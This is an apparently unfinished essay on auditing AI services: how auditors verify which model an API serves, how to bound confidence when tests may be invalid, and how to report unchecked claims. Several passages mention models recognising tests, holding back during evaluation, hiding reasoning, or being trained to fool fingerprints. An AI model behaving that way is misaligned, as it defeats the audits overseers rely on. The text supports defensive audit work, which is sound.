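An auditor with good test results and complete logs may still not know which model produced them, because a company can change what runs behind its API without notice. It might retrain the weights, or compress them to save money by storing each number with fewer bits. It might also switch off a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

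Some of these changes are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Three times that year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, which the company blamed on rogue employees or bad updates. An auditor who tested either service during one of these incidents would have described a system that its developer did not intend to offer.

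The table lists the available checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the auditor needs | A substitution it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | A statement | Any, including one the provider has not noticed |
| Comparing answers with a reference copy | An API key, and a trusted copy of the model or saved answers from it | Light compression; another model answering some of the requests |
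| Fingerprinting | An API key and a library of answers from known models | A close relative; a model trained to imitate the fingerprint |
| Comparing output probabilities | Grey-box access, and a trusted copy or earlier records | Special treatment of prompts the provider recognises as tests |
| Commitment to the weights | A short code computed from the weights | Any, unless something ties the code to what ran |
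| Secure hardware | The provider's cooperation and trust in the chip maker | Changes outside the protected hardware |
| Proof of computation | The provider's cooperation and a commitment | Changes outside the proved calculation; answers that come without a proof |

A provider can easily state which model it is serving, but even an honest provider can be wrong, as the Claude bugs show. Asking the model is no better. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models about their size and compression, and the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt identified the models as Llama, they usually gave a false name. Repeating a standard benchmark doesn't help much either. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a version compressed to 8 bits scored 77.8%.

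### A statistical test of identity

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy and from the service, and asks whether one model could have produced both sets. The test checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. It does not look for identical answers, because a model seldom gives the same long answer twice.

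In the main version there are 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The auditor collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 from each in all, and cuts them off at 50 tokens. To compare two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. Call that count k. The test statistic is

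D = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)],

where E means an average, P and P′ are two answers from the reference copy, and Q and Q′ are two from the service. If the service runs the reference model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose instead that answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sources match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

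To learn whether 6 is surprisingly large, the auditor draws two new samples from the reference copy, calculates D for them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these values are at least 6, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference. A service that runs the reference model will still fail this test about one time in 20.

When Gao and colleagues simulated services that had compressed or watermarked their models, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time. It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials.

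They then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Using a stricter 1% threshold and repeating each test ten times, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of the 31 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The answers were also less varied than they should have been, so the cause may have been how Perplexity sampled words and not the weights. The test can't distinguish between these two causes. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test, though Gao and colleagues say they shared nothing with the companies before publication.

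### Partial swaps and close relatives

A provider can make detection much harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests. D is a squared distance, so if another model answers a share ε of requests, D is multiplied by ε². In the example above, a service that swapped 20% of its traffic would have a D of 0.24, compared with 6 for a full swap. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. When a compressed version answered 20% of requests, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag a service that made no swap. On smaller models, it caught compression less than 20% of the time even when the compressed version answered every request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three tests, none of which reliably detected 8-bit versions of two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

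Fingerprinting can do better on mixed traffic because a single unusual answer may reveal the other model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random numbers or strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases. In favourable cases, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the share of queries answered by the other model. With 80 queries, their method caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. The 85% applies to 218 of the 272 model pairs tested; the other 54 were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related.

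In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used another fingerprinting method to test 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. Two of the resellers sold "GPT-5" services that answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. To measure error rates, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted another model. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, while the equality test missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. These rates are for providers that aren't trying to fool the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that a provider can train a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

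An auditor can identify a model correctly and still be misled about its behaviour. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

A model can fail an identity test without any fraud. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, because of differences in compression and low-level software. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask what changed. The auditor can then rerun some of the original safety tests to investigate whether the change matters for safety.

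### Output probabilities and shared random numbers

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and these probabilities are much more sensitive than the text to small changes in the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends a service the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the probabilities. The test then checks whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. It can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the equality test.

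The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two of the companies they contacted replied but declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method also needs providers to return probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, did so.

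For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the weights can change which of the two the model outputs. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. Both kinds of monitoring can show that a service has changed since some starting date, but not which model it was running at the start.

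A provider can offer stronger evidence by sharing its random numbers. A model chooses each token by combining its calculated probabilities with a random draw, so anyone with the same weights and draws can repeat the choice. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. The rest differ because chips round numbers slightly differently. They could detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The method adds no work for the provider, but the verifier has to run a trusted copy of the model over the finished text, and getting that copy is the obstacle when the model is closed.

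### Commitments, secure hardware and proofs

A developer can commit to a set of weights without revealing them by publishing their hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects a log. This takes almost no effort. If the developer later shows an auditor a file, the auditor can check whether it is the one the developer committed to. But the hash doesn't show which file answered the auditor's prompts. An auditor on the developer's premises can make sure of this by hashing the file, loading it and running the tests on it directly.

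A remote auditor needs some other link between the hash and the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the provider also commits to the model's internal values for each answer, then reveals those along a path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system that proves the whole calculation took 388 seconds. The newer method's evidence is larger, though, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB. The method also checks only the revealed path, so it could miss an alteration elsewhere in the network.

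Secure hardware can produce a signed record of which model was tested. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the software loaded into this area and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the score. After release, users can get a signed record showing that the model answering them has the same hash as the audited one.

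Schnabl and colleagues' prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor, since the protection only about doubled the cost. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip has built-in protection, which Cai and colleagues found reduced throughput by 15% with one request and by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. For a model that fits on one such chip, cost is no longer a good reason to refuse. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection did not yet extend across several graphics chips, which the largest models need.

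Attestation requires an auditor to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and researchers have found ways to attack this kind of hardware. It also covers only what the chip measured, so a filter or system prompt on another machine can change without affecting the record. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to submit a compressed model for the audit and deploy the full one, with the hardware certifying that the compressed model was made from the full one. The two can perform differently. Their compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, although a difference in set-up explains part of the gap.

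A proof of computation removes the need to trust a chip. The provider translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that the provider has numbers satisfying all of them. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and anyone can check it within seconds, but producing it takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes more than 13 minutes. Systems that prove whole answers have reached 86 to 174 tokens per minute, on models with fewer than 300 million parameters. The vendor of a commercial system called Attestable reports a much higher speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, which would be quick enough for many ordinary uses.

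An audit can rely on proofs for selected texts instead of a proof of every answer. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor chooses some text and the developer proves the committed model's score on it, using the same measure as in training. A 512-token challenge took from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters. At the slower speed, a thousand challenges would take about 36 hours.

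A valid proof can be about the wrong model, so in *NanoZK* (2026) the verifier has to compare the commitment inside the proof with the one for the announced model. A provider could also supply proofs during the audit and stop afterwards. A proof about the weights doesn't cover the filters around them, so it would not have revealed Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap.

### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, an auditor can download the file, compare its hash with the published one and run it locally. The auditor then knows exactly which weights they tested, and also has the reference copy that equality tests and replay require.

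The model people use may differ from the one that was tested, because hosting companies often compress models and other users train them further. A mismatched hash proves that a model is not identical to the original, but doesn't show whether someone made it from the original. Statistical comparison of the models' answers can help. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to give more similar answers than models of the same size, so a strong resemblance suggests a common origin. But the auditor still can't tell whether a service is running a modified copy, a sister model or a separate model trained on similar text. If someone runs a copy privately, the auditor can't query it.

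Further training may change the behaviour that the audit measured. An auditor should therefore identify the published file by its hash and state that the finding applies only to that file, not to modified copies.

### Findings that expire

An auditor who has only an API key can't prove the identity of a closed model, and should make a dated claim about the service instead. It might read:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, the auditor tested the service that the developer calls Model X, through its API and with the settings listed below. The service completed none of the 400 dangerous tasks. The auditor did not verify which weights produced the answers. The developer stated that they were the weights it intended to release. This finding expires on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the weights, compression, system prompt or filters change.

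The dates matter because a service that passes a check in one period may behave differently in the next, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out about their own checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also want auditors to review major changes as they happen and to monitor APIs continuously. An audit that aims for a high assurance level would also need one of the stronger identity checks, since it is supposed to depend less on the company's statements.

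A finding can lapse on time only if somebody notices the change. The developer can promise to announce changes, but it can't announce a bug it doesn't know about. The auditor should therefore save the service's answers to a fixed set of prompts during the audit, to use in place of the missing reference copy. On release day, the auditor can use an equality test to compare them with the public service's answers, and can repeat the test for as long as the finding is in force. Some of the prompts should be requests that the filters ought to block, because a change to the filters may not affect the answers to other prompts.

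Frequent testing produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag an unchanged service about 18 times a year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues avoided this by reporting a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but this threshold misses smaller changes. An auditor could instead keep a sensitive test and repeat it with new samples after each alarm. If the difference persists, the auditor should suspend the finding, ask the developer what changed and rerun part of the safety testing. Moving the same weights to different chips might need only a short retest, whereas new weights would need a new audit. If the developer won't explain the difference, the auditor should withdraw the finding.

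## How far should confidence fall when evidence is missing?

An auditor who can't inspect a model, read complete logs or prove which weights were running has to consider whether the test results are misleading. The model may have recognised the tests, or the service may have run a different version. More work may not remove these doubts, but the auditor can use a short calculation to estimate how much they matter. A small doubt about whether a test is valid often matters far more than the test's result.

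### A small doubt about the test

Suppose clean tests support a failure rate of at most y, but there is a probability x that the tests are invalid. If they are valid, the model fails at most a share y of the time. If they are invalid, the auditor has learned nothing, and the most cautious assumption is that the model always fails. The probability that it fails on the next task is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

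Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) derived this bound for safety-critical software in *Confidence*. With 3,000 clean tests, y is about 0.001. A 5% chance that the tests are invalid raises the bound to about 0.051, or 1 in 20, 50 times the rate the tests alone would support.

Running 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000 lowers y to 0.0001, but the bound only falls from 0.0510 to 0.0501. Halving the doubt about the tests' validity, with only 3,000 tests, lowers the bound to 0.026. An auditor with time for one more piece of work should therefore check whether the tests are valid before running more of them.

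The formula also shows that a safety margin may do little to offset doubt. An engineer who needs to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 might collect evidence for 1 in 10,000 and hope that the extra factor of ten covers the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that this works only if the engineer is 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. If the requirement were 1 in 100,000, the engineer would need more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that a real expert would claim that much or be believed.

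Assuming that the model always fails is extreme, and an auditor with separate evidence can replace it with a lower rate. Suppose records of ordinary use show that the model fails at most once in 100 tasks, however reliable the tests are. The bound becomes 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 700. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this fallback a backup claim. He imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger who can't tell the two kinds apart faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the bad 10%. If a backup claim showed that even the bad models crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

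A backup claim helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main claim. For example, if the worry is that a model recognises tests, adding more tests it can recognise doesn't help.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an auditor estimates before testing that a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and sound models always pass the test. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. If flawed models pass one time in ten, 910 models pass and 10 of those are flawed, so a pass lowers the probability of a flaw to 1.1%. If flawed models pass nine times in ten, 990 models pass and 90 of those are flawed, so a pass lowers the probability only to 9.1%.

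| How often flawed models pass | Probability of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

Missing evidence makes a flawed model more likely to pass, so the auditor's estimate should stay closer to the 10% it started from. Missing evidence alone should not raise it above 10% unless the reason for the gap is suspicious, as it may be when a developer refuses to disclose something.

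An auditor who reports being "91% confident that the model is sound" after the weak test is telling the truth, but was already 90% confident before the test. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that high confidence in a claim may come mostly from what people believed beforehand. They advise judging evidence by how much it changes the probability of the claim, and the weak test changed it by less than one percentage point.

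Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. If a flawed model passes each test nine times in ten, passing ten tests would reduce a 10% probability of a flaw to 3.7%. But a model that passes because it recognises the test will probably recognise the next one too. Suppose half of all flawed models recognise this kind of test and always pass, and the other half always fail. One pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 5.3%, and further passes do not lower it.

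### Working from the worst plausible belief

These calculations need a starting belief, and experts find it hard to state theirs exactly. An expert might be willing to say only "I am 95% confident that this system fails less than once in 2,000 tasks". Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference updates each of them on the test results and gives the most pessimistic answer.

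Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what the worst beliefs look like. Before any testing, they put a 95% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 5% on certain failure, which gives the doubt formula again. A single clean task rules out certain failure. The 5% then moves to some lower failure rate z. After n clean tasks, the probability that the next one fails is

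[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n y + x(1 − z)^n z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n],

and the worst z is the one that makes this as large as possible. If z is very high, the system would probably have failed already. If it is very low, the system does little harm.

| Clean tasks | Worst-case probability that the next task fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 |
| 1 | 0.0133 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
| 50 | 0.00088 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 |

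Here 50 clean tasks reduce the bound by a factor of almost 60, while 27,000 extra tests barely changed it in the earlier example. The results differ because the expert's 5% doubt here is only about the system. Bishop and colleagues assume that the tasks accurately represent real use and that the grader never misses a failure. An auditor who doubts the tests themselves can't use this table for further tests of the same kind. But 50 carefully checked tasks from real use could be stronger evidence than thousands of artificial ones.

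The bound never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many clean tasks the expert sees, because the expert didn't say how likely lower rates are. It could fall further if the expert also gave some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability were 50%, the bound after 1,000 clean tasks would be about 1 in 5,300. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably give this probability for a very simple system that engineers have partly proved correct. It would be much harder to defend for a large language model.

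The method can give overly optimistic answers in two ways. The worst-case beliefs for estimating whether the next task will fail differ from those for estimating whether the failure rate is below some limit. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using one in place of the other always errs towards unjustified optimism. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that assuming independent tests can also make the answer far too optimistic, and derives bounds that allow for doubt about this assumption.

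If an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, passing more of them can even reduce confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this eventually happens if the assessor had too little confidence in the system to begin with. A long run without failures might mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests are so alike that they amount to a single test. An assessor who never trusted the system may find the second explanation more likely as the run gets longer.

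### Assurance 2.0

A safety case usually contains many claims, each open to its own doubts. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging such cases. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an argument that a frontier model could not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.

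Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so part of the argument relies on the claim that the developer will detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. In this hypothetical example, monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the model is offline a day after that.

An assessor first checks the logic. One, five and one add up to seven only if nobody delays between the steps, so Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state this condition as a separate claim, called a side-claim. The assessor also checks whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough to treat the claim as true.

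The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Here, a successful drill supports the claim that staff can take the model offline in a day, but other evidence suggests that they would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Until the developer resolves this defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The developer can resolve it by showing that the doubt is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument.

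Some doubts will remain, and the developer may accept them if the risk they pose is small enough. Barrett and colleagues found this risk difficult to estimate for frontier AI. For example, if monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, the assessor has to estimate how much harm the attack could do before anyone noticed, even though nobody has foreseen it.

Under Assurance 2.0, an auditor assigns a probability to an argument only after it has passed these checks. For example, if a developer says that nobody suppressed a model's abilities but this hasn't been verified, a defeater remains open. The auditor can't outweigh that defeater with high confidence in the rest of the argument.

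As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the claims about detection, updating and removal 60%, 90% and 80% likely. Multiplying these probabilities, and allowing for doubts about the side-claims, gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day limit. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% confidence by multiplying, each of the seven parts of this small argument would have to be about 99.3% certain. If each were 95% certain, the result would be only 70%, and a full safety case has many more parts.

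### How doubts combine

Multiplying probabilities is right only for some arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend it generally, because it makes long and careful arguments look worse than short ones. They think it was right for the seven-day limit, where each step depends on the one before. In their example of three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the overall confidence depends heavily on how the claims relate to one another.

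| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about how their doubts overlap | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and their doubts are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each addresses the same risk, and their doubts overlap completely | 90% |
| Each addresses the same risk, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

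An auditor without strong evidence may not be able to reach the last row by combining several weak lines of evidence, because those lines usually have something in common and so aren't independent. If each of two lines alone would make the auditor 49% confident, the combined confidence is 74% if the lines are independent, but anywhere from 49% to 98% if the auditor doesn't know how they are related.

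Suppose an auditor relies on a model's test results and on its written reasoning during the tests. Both could mislead if the model knows it is being tested. Say there is an 8% chance that this makes both worthless, and a separate 2% chance for each source that it is wrong for some other reason. With the test results alone, the auditor faces a 9.8% chance that the evidence is wrong. Adding the written reasoning lowers the chance that both sources are wrong only to 8.0%. If the two sources failed independently, each with a 9.8% chance of being wrong, that figure would be about 1%.

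Evidence that could fail for a different reason than the tests, such as incident records from everyday work, would help more. But both could still fail for the same reason. If the same AI model grades the test answers and reviews the incidents, one blind spot in that model could make both unreliable.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the independence of two pieces of evidence as a separate claim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. The assessor is only 90% confident that they are independent, and multiplying by 90% gives 89.5%. That is too low, because on their own model even complete overlap would leave the 95% from testing. Giving 90% weight to the 99.5% figure and 10% weight to the 95% figure yields 99%.

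A second line of evidence can also reduce confidence. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an argument that combined testing with a proof that the software met its specification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. But a mistake in the specification could undermine both the proof and the grading of the tests, and with some starting beliefs, a successful proof lowered overall confidence. Confidence in a language model could fall in a similar way. If a model performs perfectly in one test and then in a second where even good models usually make a few mistakes, the auditor might reasonably suspect that it recognised both tests.

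The British nuclear industry guards against counting the same evidence twice. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes a justification with two parts, one about how well the manufacturer built the system and the other about independent checks of the result. Nobody can count the same use of a technique in both parts.

### Three ways to discount

Once an auditor has decided how much doubt remains, they can allow for it by lowering the probability, widening the safety margin, or weakening the claim. These three methods deal with different problems.

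An auditor who lowers the probability still claims that the model fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, but with less confidence. This suits a doubt about whether a test is valid at all, because the reader can see how likely the evidence is to be worthless. But the reader must then decide what to do with that probability. Bishop and colleagues report that when the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was being licensed in the early 1990s, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in the software's claimed reliability, and whether being "sufficiently confident" meant treating the claimed figure as true.

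Widening the margin means claiming less than the evidence suggests, for example 1 failure in 100 tasks instead of 1 in 1,000. Safety assessors often do this by moving a system down one safety integrity level, which allows ten times as many failures. Bloomfield and colleagues justify this by explaining that a failure rate can't be less than zero but can be much higher than expected, so uncertainty raises the average of the possible rates more than it changes the best guess. In their model, an assessor's best guess is 3 failures per 1,000 demands. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the true rate is below 10 per 1,000, the average is above 10 per 1,000.

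They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 10 per 1,000, but the average failure rate implied by their answers was at that limit. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest moving a system down two levels, a factor of 100, when the case for it rests mainly on expert judgement and having followed the right procedures.

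A margin works well when a measurement may be wrong by a moderate factor. METR used this kind of margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it allowed for longer tasks than it had projected. But no ordinary margin covers the possibility that a model was holding back throughout, because the measurement could then be wrong by any amount. In the doubt formula, a wider margin raises y but doesn't change x.

A developer can weaken the claim its safety case is meant to support. Instead of claiming that a model poses no cyber risk, it could claim that the probability of an attack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated limit. Barrett and colleagues note that the evidence may justify much more confidence in the weaker claim. An auditor can weaken the claim further and state only that the model did not complete certain attacks when prompted in certain ways. That claim may be almost certain,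 but it doesn't show that the model is safe to release.

A weaker claim is useful only if the decision can still rest on it. At Sizewell B, the reactor's shutdown software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. Bishop and colleagues report that tests after the plant was licensed supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

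When nobody can yet produce the evidence, weakening the claim is usually the most honest choice, because the auditor has no basis for setting a probability or a margin. An auditor who uses several discounts should say which doubt each one covers. Otherwise the auditor may count the same doubt twice, and readers can't correct for it.

### Are the numbers invented?

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn the varied evidence in a safety case into single numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves admit that the probabilities in one of their examples were "plucked from the air".

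Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that the methods could give absurd results. In one example, the safety of a system depended on a complete list of hazards. When the researchers cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject this argument as unsound before calculating anything. Their reply addresses the extreme case but doesn't show where an auditor should get the numbers for a sound argument.

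Precise numbers can also lead people to discount better judgement. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Describing confidence in words can also mislead. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the invasion's failure. Clearly defined grades are better. In Assurance 2.0, a remaining doubt is "significant" if it is too risky to accept on its own, "minor" if it is acceptable alone but many like it might not be, and "negligible" if even many like it would not matter. The assessor must count the minor doubts, since ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. Such grades are sensible when nobody can defend a number, but they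 give little help in deciding whether another month of testing is worthwhile.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the numbers less arbitrary by having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. Others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Auditors can measure some of the numbers instead of guessing. For example, they can run an audit on models with planted flaws to see how often flawed models pass. At the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, and assuming no false alarms, a pass would reduce a 10% probability of a flaw to 4.5% with the best set-up and to 6.7% with ordinary chat alone. For a black-box auditor, the difference between those results is an estimate of how much the better tools strengthen the evidence from a pass.

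An audit that catches all 20 planted flaws could still have a true miss rate of up to 14% for such flaws, at 95% confidence, so a pass might leave up to a 1.5% probability that the model is flawed. Flaws that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

An auditor also can't get the 10% figure from planted flaws, because nobody knows what share of frontier models have serious hidden flaws. The auditor can give a range instead. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes doing this by dividing confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, software detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones. Based on those counts alone, the method gives 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty. It then adds uncertainty because the quality of the test data may be unknown. If the assessor raised uncertainty to 10% and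 reduced the other two in proportion, confidence would range from about 86% to 96%.

The auditor can then check whether the range affects the decision. Suppose the starting probability of a serious flaw is between 5% and 20%, and the developer will release the model only if the probability after testing is below 5%. If flawed models pass the test one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability to between 0.5% and 2.4%, so the developer can release the model without settling the starting probability. If flawed models pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to between 4.5% and 18.4%. The decision then depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which nobody can measure, so the developer needs a better test.

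## What should an auditor report when claims could not be checked?

An auditor who can't check an important claim still has to address it in the report. Financial auditors have standard wording for this, so an investor can tell from an audit opinion whether the auditor lacked evidence. Reports on AI models have no standard wording yet, so a reader may have to search the footnotes to learn what the auditor took on trust.

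### Opinions in financial auditing

When the evidence supports a company's accounts, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, under International Standard on Auditing 705, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means that it could affect the accounts as a whole.

| | Serious but confined to one part | Serious and pervasive |
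|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a flood destroys the stock records at one of a company's 20 warehouses. The auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the stock in that warehouse. If the flood destroyed the whole ledger, the auditor would have to issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. Unlike an adverse opinion, a disclaimer doesn't mean the auditor has concluded that the accounts are wrong.

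The same distinction is useful for AI. If an auditor assessed several dangers but couldn't see the developer's biology tests, an opinion "except for" biological dangers would be enough. The claim that training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning matters much more, because if it were false, every test result could be misleading. An auditor who has only the developer's word for that claim has no basis for an unqualified opinion that the model is safe, but can still report the test results.

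Under international standards, financial auditors must also obtain a signed letter from a company's managers confirming, for example, that they have given the auditor all relevant information. The auditor may not treat this letter as sufficient evidence on its own. If managers block access to evidence, the auditor must ask them to reconsider, tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If all this fails and the effects on the accounts could be pervasive, the auditor must resign where possible, and otherwise state that it cannot give an opinion on the accounts.

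The standards also distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states it positively, as in "the accounts give a true and fair view". Limited assurance takes much less work, often mainly questioning managers and comparing figures, and the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. That could be true whether they worked for a year or an afternoon, so they must also summarise the work they did. "We found no evidence of dangerous abilities" has the same form, and readers can't judge it without knowing what access the auditors had, how long they spent and how many tests they ran.

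### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted these ideas into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and must assume less.

| Level | Main access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
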